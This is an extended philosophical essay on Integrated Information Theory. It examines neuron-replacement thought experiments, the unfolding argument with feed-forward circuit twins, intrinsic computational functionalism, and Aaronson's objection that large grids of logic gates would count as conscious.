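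IIT's proponents can accept much of what Chalmers claims. His description of functional organization is close to a transition probability matrix, and if each neuron's replacement is a genuine unit, they agree that the copy is conscious. They disagree with him about what counts as a component. Chalmers extends his argument to a brain in which tiny people do the neurons' work and gradually take over one another's tasks, keeping written records, until one of them does everything. He thinks the experience would survive as long as the causal organization did, even if only among marks on paper. Under IIT, having one person do the work of several neurons could itself end the experience.

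### Three stages of replacement

The disagreement is easiest to locate if the replacement happens in three stages, with the same behaviour throughout.

In the first stage, surgeons replace each neuron with a dedicated circuit that has its own connections. This doesn't change the transition probability matrix at the grain of neurons or the φs of any set of neurons. If each circuit counts as a unit and no other grain now gives a higher φs, the same complex exists with the same experience.

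The second stage replaces each circuit with a device that contains a small digital computer. From the outside, each device responds just as the circuit did, and the connections between devices remain. But if the computer resembles the 117-unit machine, the device as a whole has a φs of zero and contains smaller complexes. The device is then not a unit, so one cannot simply carry over the φs of the sets that included the original circuit.

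In the third stage, all the computation moves to one external computer. The devices at first relay signals for the remaining neurons, then become redundant as more of the brain's computation moves across. No physical network with the brain's layout remains at the end. If the computer is conventional, IIT's proponents expect it to contain only tiny complexes.

Murray Shanahan introduced the external computer in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* because he thought the experiment had to remove the brain's physical feedback connections to challenge IIT. Under the later rules for units, the experience could end as early as the second stage, while those connections remain. This makes IIT's position harder to believe, since a person's consciousness could depend on what was inside a device, even if another device had the same responses and connections.

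Shanahan also takes IIT to imply that consciousness would fade gradually. The exclusion postulate suggests a more uneven process. Consider again the four-unit network that stood for two hemispheres, with A and B on the left and C and D on the right, and a crossing weight of 0.46. Suppose that one replaces D, then C, then B with devices that respond exactly as before but do not count as units. Sets without a device keep their earlier φs, and the others drop out of the comparison. The 2023 formulas then give these results:

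| Units replaced | Set with the highest φs | φs of that set |
|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C and D | 0.58 |
| D | A and B | 0.55 |
| D and C | A and B | 0.55 |
| D, C and B | none | 0 |

Replacing D also removes C from the subject, although C is unchanged. Replacing C then makes no difference, and replacing B ends the subject. φs hardly changes until B is replaced, but the quantity of consciousness, Φ, could fall sharply when D is replaced, because two units can have at most 3 distinctions and four can have up to 15. In a brain with billions of neurons, most single replacements would presumably have very little effect, but some could remove a large group of neurons from the subject at once.

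IIT's proponents therefore have to accept some of the sudden changes that Chalmers finds implausible. They can answer that these changes don't happen at arbitrary points, because each happens where one set's φs overtakes another's. *Consciousness* adds that many laws of physics, such as the principle of least action, also select a maximum or minimum. This comparison helps only a little, because the principle of least action selects the path of an object that exists anyway, whereas the exclusion postulate determines whether there is a subject at all.

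### Twin Tononi

Shanahan asks what would happen if Tononi's own neurons were replaced without his knowledge. The resulting Twin Tononi behaves exactly as Tononi would, so he goes on defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his head, in which the biological neurons are inactive and a computer is producing everything he says.

Twin Tononi could refuse to believe the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Refusing to believe the scan would be unreasonable. He would be unlikely to deny that he is conscious, since Tononi and Koch call their own consciousness the one fact they are absolutely certain of, and the Twin reasons as they do. Shanahan expects him to give up the objection. To defend IIT, the real Tononi would then have to say that his Twin was wrong to think he was conscious.

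Shanahan then supposes that the procedure is reversible. Someone turns Tononi into the Twin, tortures the Twin, and restores the biological brain with its connections updated. Under IIT, nobody felt the torture, but Tononi remembers it vividly. He could call the memory false and still complain about having it. So Shanahan changes the offer to $10,000 for another round, with the memory erased before the biological brain is switched back on. He doubts that even a committed and impoverished supporter of IIT would accept.

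He is probably right, but a refusal would not show much, because a person can believe IIT without being certain of it. Someone 95% confident in the theory who took the $10,000 would be accepting a 5% chance of being tortured. Most people would refuse an operation under a drug that was only 95% likely to be an anaesthetic, even if another drug was certain to erase the memory afterwards.

Another consequence of the reversal seems more troubling to me. If IIT is true, a clear memory of being in pain yesterday does not establish that anyone was in pain then.

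### What reports are evidence of

In his main objection, Shanahan argues that someone can legitimately claim to know they are conscious only if their consciousness helps cause the claim. Under IIT, a person is conscious because their brain has high integrated information, but nobody decides that they are conscious by scanning their brain and calculating its Φ. Tononi and his Twin make the same claim through matching chains of cause and effect, and the value of Φ has no role in either chain. It is therefore hard to see why Tononi's certainty should count as knowledge and the Twin's as a mistake.

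He contrasts this with an imaginary machine that calculates the integrated information (Φ) of any system, including itself. If someone replaced its parts with digital ones that lowered its Φ, it would correctly report that it was not conscious, whereas a human brain would continue to report that it was conscious.

Proponents of IIT reply that what a system does is different from what it is. A report is something a system does, and systems with very different causal structures can do the same thing. An experience is what a system is, namely its causal structure. On this view, the Twin is sincere in that he is not trying to deceive anyone, but he has no experience to describe. Tononi does not need to infer his own experience from his words or from a calculation, because he has it.

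Those who agree with the title of *Only what exists can cause* could also reply that a conscious complex causes Tononi's report but not the Twin's. But if both would say the same thing, the report still does not track the difference, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees does not measure the temperature of a room that happens to be at 20 degrees.

Shanahan acknowledges that functionalism has a similar difficulty, since people have no more access to their brain's functional organization than to its Φ. The difficulty seems less serious for functionalists, though. If the organization that produces the reports also suffices for the experience, replacing the hardware cannot remove the experience while preserving the reports. Shanahan's solution is to treat "I am conscious" as an expression of consciousness instead of a claim about it, like a magician stepping out of a box and shouting "Ta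 da!". IIT's proponents can't easily adopt this, because their axioms are meant to be true claims about experience.

Both sides make assumptions that go beyond the evidence. Chalmers assumes that a rational person whose mind is working normally cannot be massively wrong about their own experience. This seems true of the people we know, but they all have biological brains, in which the organization that produces reports has always come with a particular physical layout. We therefore cannot tell from the accuracy of their reports whether their experience depends on the organization or the layout.

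IIT's proponents assume that the layout is what matters. They also rely on reports, because researchers find out that someone was dreaming by waking them and asking. Tononi and Koch think researchers should validate a theory in healthy people before extrapolating to harder cases. That is reasonable, but results from healthy people would support a rule based on organization just as well, and some critics argue that no experiment could distinguish the two views.

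### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

The charge that IIT is "arbitrary about substrate" fails if it means that IIT favours one material over another. Chalmers warns that if experience depended on details of the material, our qualia might be dancing all the time, since the molecules in our brains constantly change. IIT largely avoids this problem because changing the molecules does not change the complex, as long as the neurons remain its units and respond in the same way.

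The description is accurate if it means depending on a causal layout that behaviour does not reveal. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that causal power in IIT depends on the physical connections, regardless of what could run virtually at a higher level. Chalmers's warning then partly applies again. The AND-gate example from Mayner and colleagues showed that a small change in the error rate can switch the preferred grain. A similar switch in a brain could alter what someone experienced without their noticing.

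Whether this dependence is also unprincipled is a separate question. Tomer Fekete examines the view that a machine's mental life, if it has any, depends only on how the machine is organized and not on what it is made of. He argues that this view must also require the machine itself to determine which level of organization counts, because its mental life cannot depend on an outside observer. That is a good reason to ask whether the neurons in a simulation are real components or only a way of describing the computer.

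The requirement that a subject have real components doesn't justify every condition IIT places on them. A circuit that updates two simulated neurons in turn has real effects on both, whether or not anyone is observing it. One could therefore accept that requirement and still reject the rule that two components may never share a circuit. Without that rule, some neuromorphic chips that now seem to fail might qualify as subjects.

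## Two circuits with the same behaviour

Proponents of IIT and their functionalist critics disagree even about circuits of two or three units, where one can check the numbers by hand. Under IIT, a circuit without feedback has a φs of zero as a whole and so cannot be a single subject. Yet it can often behave exactly like a circuit with feedback.

### Removing the feedback

Two circuits each have two on/off units and receive the same on/off signal from outside. The first is a toy example from *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. Its unit A always copies B's last state. B copies A's last state when the signal is off and takes the opposite state when the signal is on.

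In the second circuit, C flips when the signal is on and otherwise keeps its state. D flips when C is on and otherwise keeps its state. An observer sees only A in the first circuit and only D in the second.

| Step | Signal | A (visible) | B | C | D (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | on | off | on | on |
| 1 | on | off | on | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | off | on |
| 3 | on | on | on | off | on |
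| 4 | off | on | off | on | on |
| 5 | off | off | on | on | off |

A and D match at every step, and would do so for any sequence of signals. C is on exactly when A and B differ. When they differ, D flips to B's state, and A takes B's state too.

While the signal stays off, A and B are the copying pair from earlier, with a φs of 2 ibits. In the second circuit, C affects D but D never affects C, so C and D together have a φs of zero. But each unit alone has a φs of 1 ibit, because it depends on its own last state. So under IIT, the first circuit is one very small subject, and the second is two even smaller ones.

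The cap that Mayner and colleagues introduced would lower the φs of A and B to zero too, but the problem returns if A and B make occasional random errors. Their φs then rises above zero, and a circuit without feedback can still match their behaviour statistically if two extra units supply the errors.

Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, describe how to find such a twin. Their method divides the circuit's states into two equal groups, chosen so that all the states in a group are followed by states in a single group. The first unit of the new circuit records which group the state is in. Each group is then halved in the same way to get the second unit, and so on until every state has its own pattern of ons and offs. In the example, A and B match in one group of states and differ in the other, and C records which group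 the state is in.

Many circuits have no such groups. For those, Hanson and Walker rely on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a 1965 result in computer science. It implies that any machine with finitely many states has an equivalent made of simpler components in a cascade, where components influence only those that come later. The equivalent may be larger than the original. They infer that every system with positive Φ has an equivalent whose Φ is zero.

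That claim is too strong if the components must be on/off units. If three units copy one another in a ring and only one starts on, the pattern repeats every three steps. In a cascade, the first unit depends only on itself, so it settles into repeating every one or two steps. Each later unit either keeps the period of the units before it or doubles it. The cascade's period is therefore always a power of two, so it can't match the ring forever. The theorem avoids this problem by allowing components with more than two states.

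However, one can match any circuit for a limited time by unrolling it, which means giving each time step its own copy of every unit. Each step's copies receive signals only from the previous step's copies, so there is no feedback. With steps of 30 milliseconds, matching a brain for a minute would take 2,000 copies of every unit. This is impractical, but every experiment ends, so a finite match is enough for an objection about experiments.

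### A tollbooth with and without feedback

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) presents two circuits simple enough for anyone to build on a table. Each controls a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after receiving eight quarters, so it must cycle through eight internal states.

Both circuits store the count in three flip-flops, components that each hold one bit and can keep, set, clear or flip it at every clock tick. The circuits therefore have the same amount of memory, three bits for eight states. They differ in which bit pattern represents each count, so the designer has to connect the flip-flops differently in each circuit.

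| Coins received | Bits, with feedback | Bits, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or 8) | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

Hanson and Walker assigned the first set of patterns at random, and the resulting circuit needs connections in both directions. The second set is binary counting with the smallest digit first. With each coin, the first bit flips, the second flips if the first is on, and the third flips if the first two are on, so no bit depends on a later one. This works because eight is a power of two. If the toll were three quarters, no cascade of on/off units could keep count forever.

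Hanson and Walker calculated Φ for both circuits with PyPhi, a software package for IIT calculations, using version 3.0 of the theory, which Oizumi and colleagues published in 2014. They found that the first circuit has a Φ above zero in all eight states and the second has a Φ of zero in all eight.

In version 4.0 (2023), if each flip-flop counts as one unit, the three bits together have a φs of zero in six of the eight states and about 0.4 ibits in the other two, after three and six coins. Even in those two states they are not a complex, because two of the bits have a higher φs, 2 ibits, without the third. The exclusion postulate makes that pair the subject. A two-bit complex also exists after four and five coins, but in the remaining four states no complex is larger than a single bit. So the circuit that Hanson and Walker call "conscious" is never one three-bit subject in version 4.0. But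 the objection still holds, because in half of the states the first tollbooth contains a two-bit complex and the second contains only single bits.

Hanson and Walker say that the two circuits differ only by a permutation of labels, and that a measure of consciousness should not depend on arbitrary labels. "Label" is misleading here, because these labels describe which flip-flops are physically on. Flipping the third bit in the second circuit would never affect the first two bits, whereas flipping it in the first circuit could change everything afterwards. The tollbooths therefore differ in cause-effect power, which is what matters according to IIT. But a driver paying the toll would see no difference, and the problem is whether any evidence about experience could reveal one.

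### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog turned this problem into a general argument against IIT and every other theory on which consciousness depends on causal structure regardless of its effect on behaviour. They call it the unfolding argument, after the procedure that removes the feedback. On Hanson and Walker's account, it runs roughly as follows:

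1. Experimenters cannot observe another person's experience. They infer it from reports and other behaviour.
2. A system without feedback can produce any behaviour that a system with feedback produces, and the other way round.
3. Inferences from behaviour must therefore be the same for both systems.
4. IIT predicts different experiences for the two.
5. If the inferences are correct, IIT is false. If its supporters reject the inferences whenever the causal structure is wrong, no experiment can count against the theory.

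The second premise holds for experiments of limited length because of unrolling, and IIT's proponents do not contest it. *What we are is more than what we do* cites the Krohn–Rhodes theorem and accepts that a system without feedback could in principle produce even complex human behaviour, though perhaps not in practice.

Hanson and Walker argue that IIT's proponents switch between two ways of inferring experience. In studies of sleep or anaesthesia, they infer it from what people do and say, but when they discuss a machine without feedback that does and says the same things, they infer it from the machine's internal organisation instead. If that organisation is used both to predict the experience and to check the prediction, the prediction cannot fail.

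Hanson and Walker discuss group complexity as an alternative to Φ. To calculate it, one first converts every circuit into a cascade, so circuits that do the same job get the same value. They admit that a single number of this kind seems much too simple to describe experience. Using this measure also presupposes an answer to the dispute, because it is designed to ignore the differences that matter in IIT.

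Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the difficulty goes well beyond feedback. Suppose an experiment yields data o. A theory predicts a set of possible experiences, pred(o), from these data, usually from brain activity. The experimenter infers one experience, inf(o), usually from reports. The theory fails if inf(o) is not in pred(o).

If a Turing machine that gives the same reports replaces the brain, the inference stays the same. But the inside of the system is completely different, so the theory may make a different prediction. If it does, the theory is wrong about the brain, the machine or both. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that if inferences are independent of predictions, any even minimally informative theory of experience is already false. If predictions and inferences depend strictly on each other, as when a theory defines consciousness as the ability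 to report, they can never conflict, so the theory is unfalsifiable.

This puts IIT's rivals in the same position. Global neuronal workspace theory also makes predictions from what happens inside the brain, and a machine with no workspace could give the same reports. Functionalists may be able to avoid the problem. According to *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020), when a general-purpose Turing machine runs a description of another machine, the functional relations between inputs, internal states and outputs stay the same. A theory based on those relations would therefore predict the same experience for both machines. But it avoids the problem only by tying its predictions closely to what the system does, which brings it closer to being unfalsifiable.

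Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma also leaves some room for a case between its two options. In real people, reports come from the brain, so they are neither independent of brain activity nor fixed by a theory's definition. Predictions and reports can conflict, but not in every imaginable combination. The proof that IIT is already false depends on machines nobody has built and on the assumption that their reports would be as trustworthy as a person's.

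### Starting from one's own experience

Most replies on behalf of IIT challenge that assumption. In the title of their 2020 reply, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues call for going "beyond functionalism/behaviorism". In an article published the same year, Niccolò Negro contrasts theories that start from experience with theories that start from what an outside observer can measure. If a theory starts from experience, reports are evidence about experience, but they do not settle who has it. I can compare my reports with my own experience, and I assume that other people resemble me enough for the same comparison to hold for them. I have no such reason to trust the reports of a machine that resembles me only in what it says.

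Albantakis (2025) turns this into a procedure in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*. We can validate a theory only through our own experience, so researchers should start with healthy adults who can report theirs, as Tononi and Koch also advise. If the theory explains these cases well, they may then extend it to infants, animals and machines. For Albantakis, a good explanation accounts for many facts in a precise, unified way, is simpler than its alternatives and makes predictions that can fail.

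Some of IIT's predictions meet the last of these conditions. For example, the theory predicts that neurons can contribute to an experience while silent, as long as their connections work. Albantakis says researchers are now testing this. IIT's prediction about synchrony failed in the Cogitate experiment, so results from humans can count against the theory.

This doesn't show that IIT escapes the dilemma. As with silicon brains, results from healthy adults would equally support a rival theory that agrees with IIT about every human brain but adds that any system with the same behaviour has the same experience. Testing the feed-forward twin would not decide between the two theories, because IIT's supporters would discount its reports. They have therefore accepted the second half of the dilemma for the twin, while avoiding it for the human brain.

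This may be reasonable. Physicists apply general relativity to the inside of black holes, from which no observer can send back a report, because the theory does so well elsewhere. But they have strong evidence for the theory's core equations, while Albantakis acknowledges that critics have challenged the testability of "strong" IIT, the claim that each experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of a complex. Most of the evidence so far concerns "weak" IIT, the more limited search for links between integrated information and consciousness in the brain, so it gives limited support to a verdict about tollbooths.

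IIT could still be a better explanation than the rival. IIT's supporters would say that feedback explains why experience is unified, whereas the rival does not explain how a chain of one-way effects could be one subject. Hanson and Walker deny that a unified experience requires a physically integrated system. A cascade can combine information from all its inputs in the last unit, and many functionalists would consider that unity enough. The two sides disagree about what the integration axiom implies, and tests on healthy adults will not settle that disagreement.

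### Intrinsic computational functionalism

A newer kind of functionalism accepts IIT's demand for a property that a system has independently of any observer. It responds to the objection that computation exists only relative to someone who interprets it. One person may call a voltage "1" and another "0", and consciousness could hardly depend on who is right. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that the voltage opens or closes a gate whatever anyone calls it. They propose that any computational property that could matter to consciousness must not depend on an observer's labels and must involve parts that constrain one another, which one could discover by intervening on the system. They present these conditions as necessary but do not claim that meeting them makes a system conscious.

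In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma (2026) had already defined one such property mathematically. Once a system's possible inputs and outputs are specified, two states count as the same if they would lead to the same outputs after every possible sequence of future inputs. Merging all such states gives the system's canonical structure. In their example, a machine with four internal states reports whether it has received an even or odd number of ones. Two states always behave as "even" and two as "odd", so the canonical structure has only two states.

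They prove that any two deterministic systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same canonical structure. Complete behaviour includes what a system would do under every possible input, even inputs that never occur. The proof uses a system's remaining behaviour after any sequence of inputs, meaning the outputs it would give for every possible continuation. The system's complete behaviour determines these outputs, whatever is inside the system. Merging equivalent states leaves exactly one state for each different remaining behaviour, so two systems with the same complete behaviour end up with the same merged states and transitions.

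By this theorem, the circuits at the start of this section have the same canonical structure. The current output reveals A's state and the next output reveals B's, so all four combinations of their states remain distinct. C and D go through matching combinations. Yet IIT gives one circuit a φs of 2 ibits and the other a φs of zero.

A brain simulation with the same complete behaviour as the brain would also have the brain's canonical structure. So would a lookup table that stored the right output for every history of inputs, but few people would accept that such a table was conscious. In their later paper on simulated consciousness, Kanai and Ma therefore treat the theorem as a special case that is not enough for consciousness. They also consider how interventions on the system would affect every relevant internal part, and what readings of those parts would show.

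The richer structure distinguishes the first circuit from its unrolled version. Holding B off for five steps takes fixing one unit in the first circuit but five different units in the unrolled one, because no single unit there plays B's role throughout. Kanai and Ma conclude that the unfolding argument shows only that the two circuits have the same outward behaviour. They leave open whether having a unit that persists matters for consciousness.

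The circuit made of C and D is a harder case for Kanai and Ma because it too has lasting parts. B's state corresponds to a combination of C's and D's states. If one may intervene only on single physical units, the two circuits have different structures. But Kanai and Ma also suggest that a system's real units might be combinations of hardware elements. If interventions on combinations are allowed, one could also intervene on the combination that corresponds to B, and the two structures would match. Until Kanai and Ma specify which combinations count as a system's real units, their view doesn't settle whether this simple feed-forward circuit has the same structure as the first.

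For simulated brains, they prove that if consciousness depends on this richer structure, then any system that physically has a conscious brain's structure has the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The result does not show that any existing simulation is conscious, but it does mean that someone who denies consciousness to a simulation has to name a relevant structure it lacks, instead of only pointing out that it is a simulation. IIT's proponents have done this for the 117-unit computer by arguing that it contains no large complex.

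They would reject several of Kanai and Ma's assumptions:

- **Units.** A combination of hardware elements that merely describes the system conveniently would not pass IIT's tests for intrinsic units.
- **Exclusion.** Kanai and Ma allow a system to support experience at several grains at once, so a simulation could be conscious even if the chip running it had a higher φs at a finer grain. The exclusion postulate rules this out.
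- **Stability.** For imperfect simulations, Kanai and Ma assume that a small change in structure makes only a small difference to conscious properties. The exclusion postulate contradicts this if the number of subjects is such a property, since a tiny weakening of the corpus callosum could turn one subject into two.

Kanai and Ma write that whether a simulation can be conscious depends on whether exclusion is true. Under IIT's other rules, though, dropping exclusion would not be enough to make a simulation on an ordinary computer conscious, because the simulated neurons would still share hardware and so would not count as units.

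*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) criticises the new functionalism from the opposite side, objecting that a causal structure is still an abstraction because systems made of different materials can share it. IIT's proponents could hardly use this objection, since their transition probability matrix also leaves out the material.

Without exclusion, the theory also no longer determines how many subjects there are. If a computer simulating a brain can support experience at several grains, one subject might belong to the simulated brain and others to the circuits running it.

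## A grid of simple logic gates

Functionalists object that IIT finds no subject in some machines that behave just like one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the opposite objection in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), arguing that simple devices that do nothing intelligent can have arbitrarily high integrated information if they are large enough.

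Aaronson wants a theory of consciousness to solve what he calls the Pretty-Hard Problem of which physical systems are conscious, and to agree with common sense wherever common sense gives a clear answer. He does not expect it to explain why anything is conscious at all. He allows that a high Φ may be necessary for consciousness, but he denies that it could be sufficient.

### A circuit that mixes numbers

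Aaronson's definition of Φ is close to the one in the earliest version of IIT. Suppose a device stores n numbers and replaces them all at each step by a fixed rule. One splits the numbers into two groups, A and B, sets those in A at random, holds those in B at their current values, and measures in bits how much the new values in B vary. One then repeats this with A and B swapped and adds the two results. The weakest split is the one with the lowest total divided by the size of its smaller group, and Φ is the undivided total for that split.

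His rule multiplies the stored numbers by a Vandermonde matrix. If the device stores a, b and c, the new values are a + b + c, a + 2b + 4c and a + 3b + 9c, each reduced to its remainder after division by a prime p. These are the values of the polynomial a + bx + cx² at x = 1, 2 and 3. Larger versions use more terms, more points and a large enough prime.

With the Vandermonde matrix, every new value depends on every old one, and if one varies any k of the old numbers and fixes the rest, any k of the new values can take every possible combination. So for any split in which the smaller group has k numbers, k × log₂ p bits cross in each direction, the maximum possible. Dependence on every old value would not by itself make Φ large. If all the new values were the same sum, together they would carry only one number's worth of information. A device that left every number unchanged would lose no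 information, but its Φ would be zero.

Because every split of this device is as good as it could be, they all have the same ratio, and the definition had no rule for ties. Depending on the split one picked, Φ could be anything from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p. Aaronson broke the tie by keeping half the rows of the matrix and using each of them twice. This gives

Φ = (n/2) × log₂ p

so doubling the number of stored values doubles Φ. He had to reduce the amount of mixing to get a definite large value, and he takes this as a sign that the definition is fragile. If n were about 10¹⁴, he estimates, Φ would exceed any plausible limit for the human brain.

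The device only evaluates a polynomial. CD and DVD players use the same arithmetic, in Reed–Solomon codes, to correct reading errors, and Aaronson does not believe that starting a DVD player creates a mind. He answers the objection that such a device has no feedback by saying that one can repeatedly feed its output back in as the next input.

A more serious objection is that a real logic gate has only a few connections, so a physical circuit for this rule might have a much lower Φ than the rule itself. Aaronson replies that sparse circuits can also mix information well. In an expander graph, any group of units that isn't too large a share of the network connects to a noticeably larger group of other units, and three wires per unit can be enough. Each unit can be an XOR gate, which switches on if an odd number of its inputs are on. Wiring a large expander takes a lot of space, but Aaronson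 points out that the brain has the same problem, and its white matter is mostly long-distance wiring.

Computer scientists had already learned that small circuits can mix their inputs thoroughly. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that functions that mix their inputs this well need large circuits. He later refuted the conjecture himself by finding well-connected networks whose size grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

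### Tononi's conscious grid

Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page reply, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that even a flat square grid would be. Tononi's Scholarpedia entry on IIT goes further, allowing that a large grid of suitable elements could be "highly conscious" with every element off and no connection to the outside world.

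A square grid mixes information less well than an expander. Cutting a grid of a million gates in half severs about a thousand links, but cutting a row of gates severs only one, however long the row is. Aaronson, not Tononi, pointed out this contrast.

| Arrangement of n gates or stored numbers | How Φ grows | Effect of making it 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's matrix | in proportion to n | Φ × 100 |
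| Expander graph | in proportion to n | about Φ × 100 |
| Square grid | as √n | about Φ × 10 |
| Single row | hardly at all | about the same Φ |

Tononi's main positive argument starts from the experience of looking at a blank screen. He thinks this seemingly empty experience contains a great deal of structure. We are aware of many locations at once, which ones are to the left or right of others, and how far apart they are, without having to work any of this out. According to IIT, something physical must account for these relations through its causal power. Tononi argues that a two-dimensional grid can do so whether its elements are on or off.

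Many areas of the cortex are also laid out as two-dimensional grids, and interfering with them can alter or abolish the experience of space. In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi modelled such an area and compared it with a network that had the same map of locations but no sideways connections. Both networks performed the same function, representing a stimulus and directing the gaze to it, but by IIT's analysis only the grid could account for why space feels extended. IIT's proponents locate the main complex in the posterior cortex. If a grid there supports the experience of space, they see no reason why a grid with the same causal structure should not do so elsewhere.

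Aaronson first mocked the blank-screen argument by remarking that smelling a rose does not mean the rose can smell you, though he later clarified that he didn't think Tononi or Koch would make that mistake. His better reply is that a rope also looks like a set of ordered points, some further left than others, so if rich spatial experience counts in favour of the grid, it should also count in favour of a row of gates. Tononi's argument needs an extra step here, because an experience of a rope could depend on a two-dimensional grid in the viewer's cortex. IIT's proponents have since modelled the felt flow of time with a small one-dimensional grid with directed connections, so they do not rule out short rows.

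### How much survives in version 4.0

Tononi noted that Aaronson had not used version 3.0, the latest at the time, but his reply did not depend on this. Aaronson's calculation does not apply directly to version 4.0, which uses φs and Φ for separate purposes. However, φs is easy to calculate for a similar network with an even number n of gates, in which each gate switches on if an odd number of the others were on one step earlier.

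Under the 2023 formulas, removing even one input leaves a gate as likely to be on as off, a loss of 1 ibit. The ratio of loss to N is lowest when all n − 1 inputs to a gate are removed, and it is the same whether this is done to one gate or to all of them. Under the convention for ties, the largest loss is used, so φs is n ibits. No smaller set of gates has a φs that high, so the whole network is one complex, and its φs grows without limit as n increases.

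The contrast between grids and rows also holds. If each state of a square grid of XOR gates has only one possible predecessor, φs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the grid's side. A row's φs never exceeds 2 ibits, and if its gates make occasional errors, a short stretch of the row has a higher φs than the whole row.

Errors also limit the fully connected network. If each gate works correctly 98.2% of the time, φs peaks at about 20 ibits with around 55 gates, then falls because the chance that all the gates work correctly keeps shrinking. Electronic gates are much more reliable. With one error in a billion, the peak comes at about a billion gates and 370 million ibits. Patrick, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, raised a similar point when he suggested that a diamond's lattice of atoms might count as conscious, then noticed that a vibration would fade into the noise before crossing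 a large stone.

Under the cap on φs that Mayner and colleagues introduced in 2026, a network of perfect gates has a φs of zero, whatever its size. Networks whose gates are right 98.2% of the time reach at most about 5 ibits, and those whose gates make one error in a billion reach about 29. Enlarging the network still raises φs up to a point, but φs no longer grows without limit as it did in Aaronson's example.

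His DVD player is also probably not a single subject under version 4.0. Its decoder is ordinary clocked circuitry, so it would probably break up into tiny complexes, as the 117-unit computer did. Even a chip laid out as a grid might not be a single subject, because the memory cell that holds each gate's state might disqualify the gate as a unit, just as it might disqualify a silicon neuron. The objection is therefore strongest for a purpose-built grid whose elements qualify as units, which is the kind Tononi accepted.

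None of these figures is the grid's Φ, and Albantakis and colleagues' worked examples are all small networks. They expect Φ to be highest in lattices whose units do different jobs, so a grid of identical gates may have much less Φ than a specialised lattice of the same size. But they set no limit on a grid's size, and the number of possible distinctions and relations rises so steeply with size that a large enough grid might still have more Φ than a brain.

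The exclusion postulate does not prevent an isolated grid from counting as a subject, because the grid may overlap with no system that has a higher φs. Ruling the grid out would require a further condition that IIT's axioms do not supply.

### Clear cases

Aaronson thinks a theory that counts the grid as conscious has failed before anyone tests it. If a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, we would replace the thermometer, because part of what we mean by heat is whatever boiling water has more of than ice does. Physicists' later definition of temperature in terms of moving molecules succeeded partly because it agreed with such clear cases. For consciousness, his clear cases include people, who are conscious when not under anaesthetic, and rocks, walls and Reed–Solomon codes, which are not. He would trust a theory about fetuses, coma patients or AI systems only after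 it got these cases right.

Tononi compares this reliance on common sense to the old certainty that the Sun goes around the Earth. He wants to test against empirical facts instead, such as the fact that our consciousness depends on the cortex and not on the cerebellum. Aaronson finds this inconsistent. He argues that if we can't assume a grid of gates is unconscious, we can't assume the cerebellum is either, since it could have a separate experience that it can't report. He would more readily attribute consciousness to the cerebellum than to the grid.

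A commenter called Matt defended Tononi by arguing that losing the cerebellum hardly changes what people report, which is direct evidence that it lies outside the subject who does the reporting. A theory that draws borders around subjects can therefore be right or wrong about the cerebellum's place. This seems correct, but IIT also implies that the cerebellum contains no large complex of its own. The surgical evidence doesn't test that claim, just as it doesn't test IIT's claim about the grid.

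Another commenter, Adam McKenty, questioned the thermometer comparison because we can feel heat in many objects, but each of us can observe consciousness in only one. He imagines people who could feel heat only in an electric kettle. They would notice that the kettle was hot when it was plugged in and steaming, and they would be sure that a frying pan could never be hot because it has no plug. Their rule would work for kettles and similar appliances but be badly wrong about heat in general.

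Aaronson agreed with the point about heat but said that his clear cases concern the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. IIT's proponents deny that intelligence and experience have to go together, so the grid's lack of intelligence cannot by itself persuade them that it has no experience.

The intuition that the grid has no experience is also weak evidence, because we would have it whether or not it were true. If the grid did have an experience of empty space, it would look exactly as it does now, and we would feel just as certain that it had none. The intuition may still be evidence about how we use the word "conscious", as Aaronson says. But most people would explain the word by pointing to their own experience, not by listing objects that lack it, and it is no contradiction to say that there is something it is like to be a grid.

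I don't think the grid refutes IIT, but it does mean the theory needs more evidence. Aaronson is also right that the axioms alone cannot justify the theory. He is more confident that his toaster is unconscious than he is in any of IIT's postulates, and he cannot see how they lead to one particular formula for Φ, given that the formula has changed with each version.

### A grid and a simulated person

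IIT's conclusion about grids is harder to accept when compared with its conclusion about computers. IIT's proponents expect a conventional computer that simulates a person to contain only tiny complexes, whereas a large enough grid of suitable elements could have a far higher Φ while doing nothing at all. Another commenter, Alexander Vlasov, pointed out that, under IIT, a grid could be highly conscious while a conventional computer simulating it was not.

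In IIT, a grid whose gates are all off can still be a subject, provided the gates are able to switch on. A unit that is off but able to switch on has causal power, whereas a unit that is stuck off has none. In the preprint of version 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues examined a five-unit complex with a Φ of 10.79. When they fixed one unit permanently in the off state, it dropped out of the complex, and Φ fell to 3.31.

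These two verdicts are consistent, since both follow from the view that experience depends on how physical parts affect one another and not on what they accomplish. The grid adds no new difficulty for someone who already accepts that view, but it shows anyone still undecided how far the view departs from our usual reasons for thinking something is conscious.

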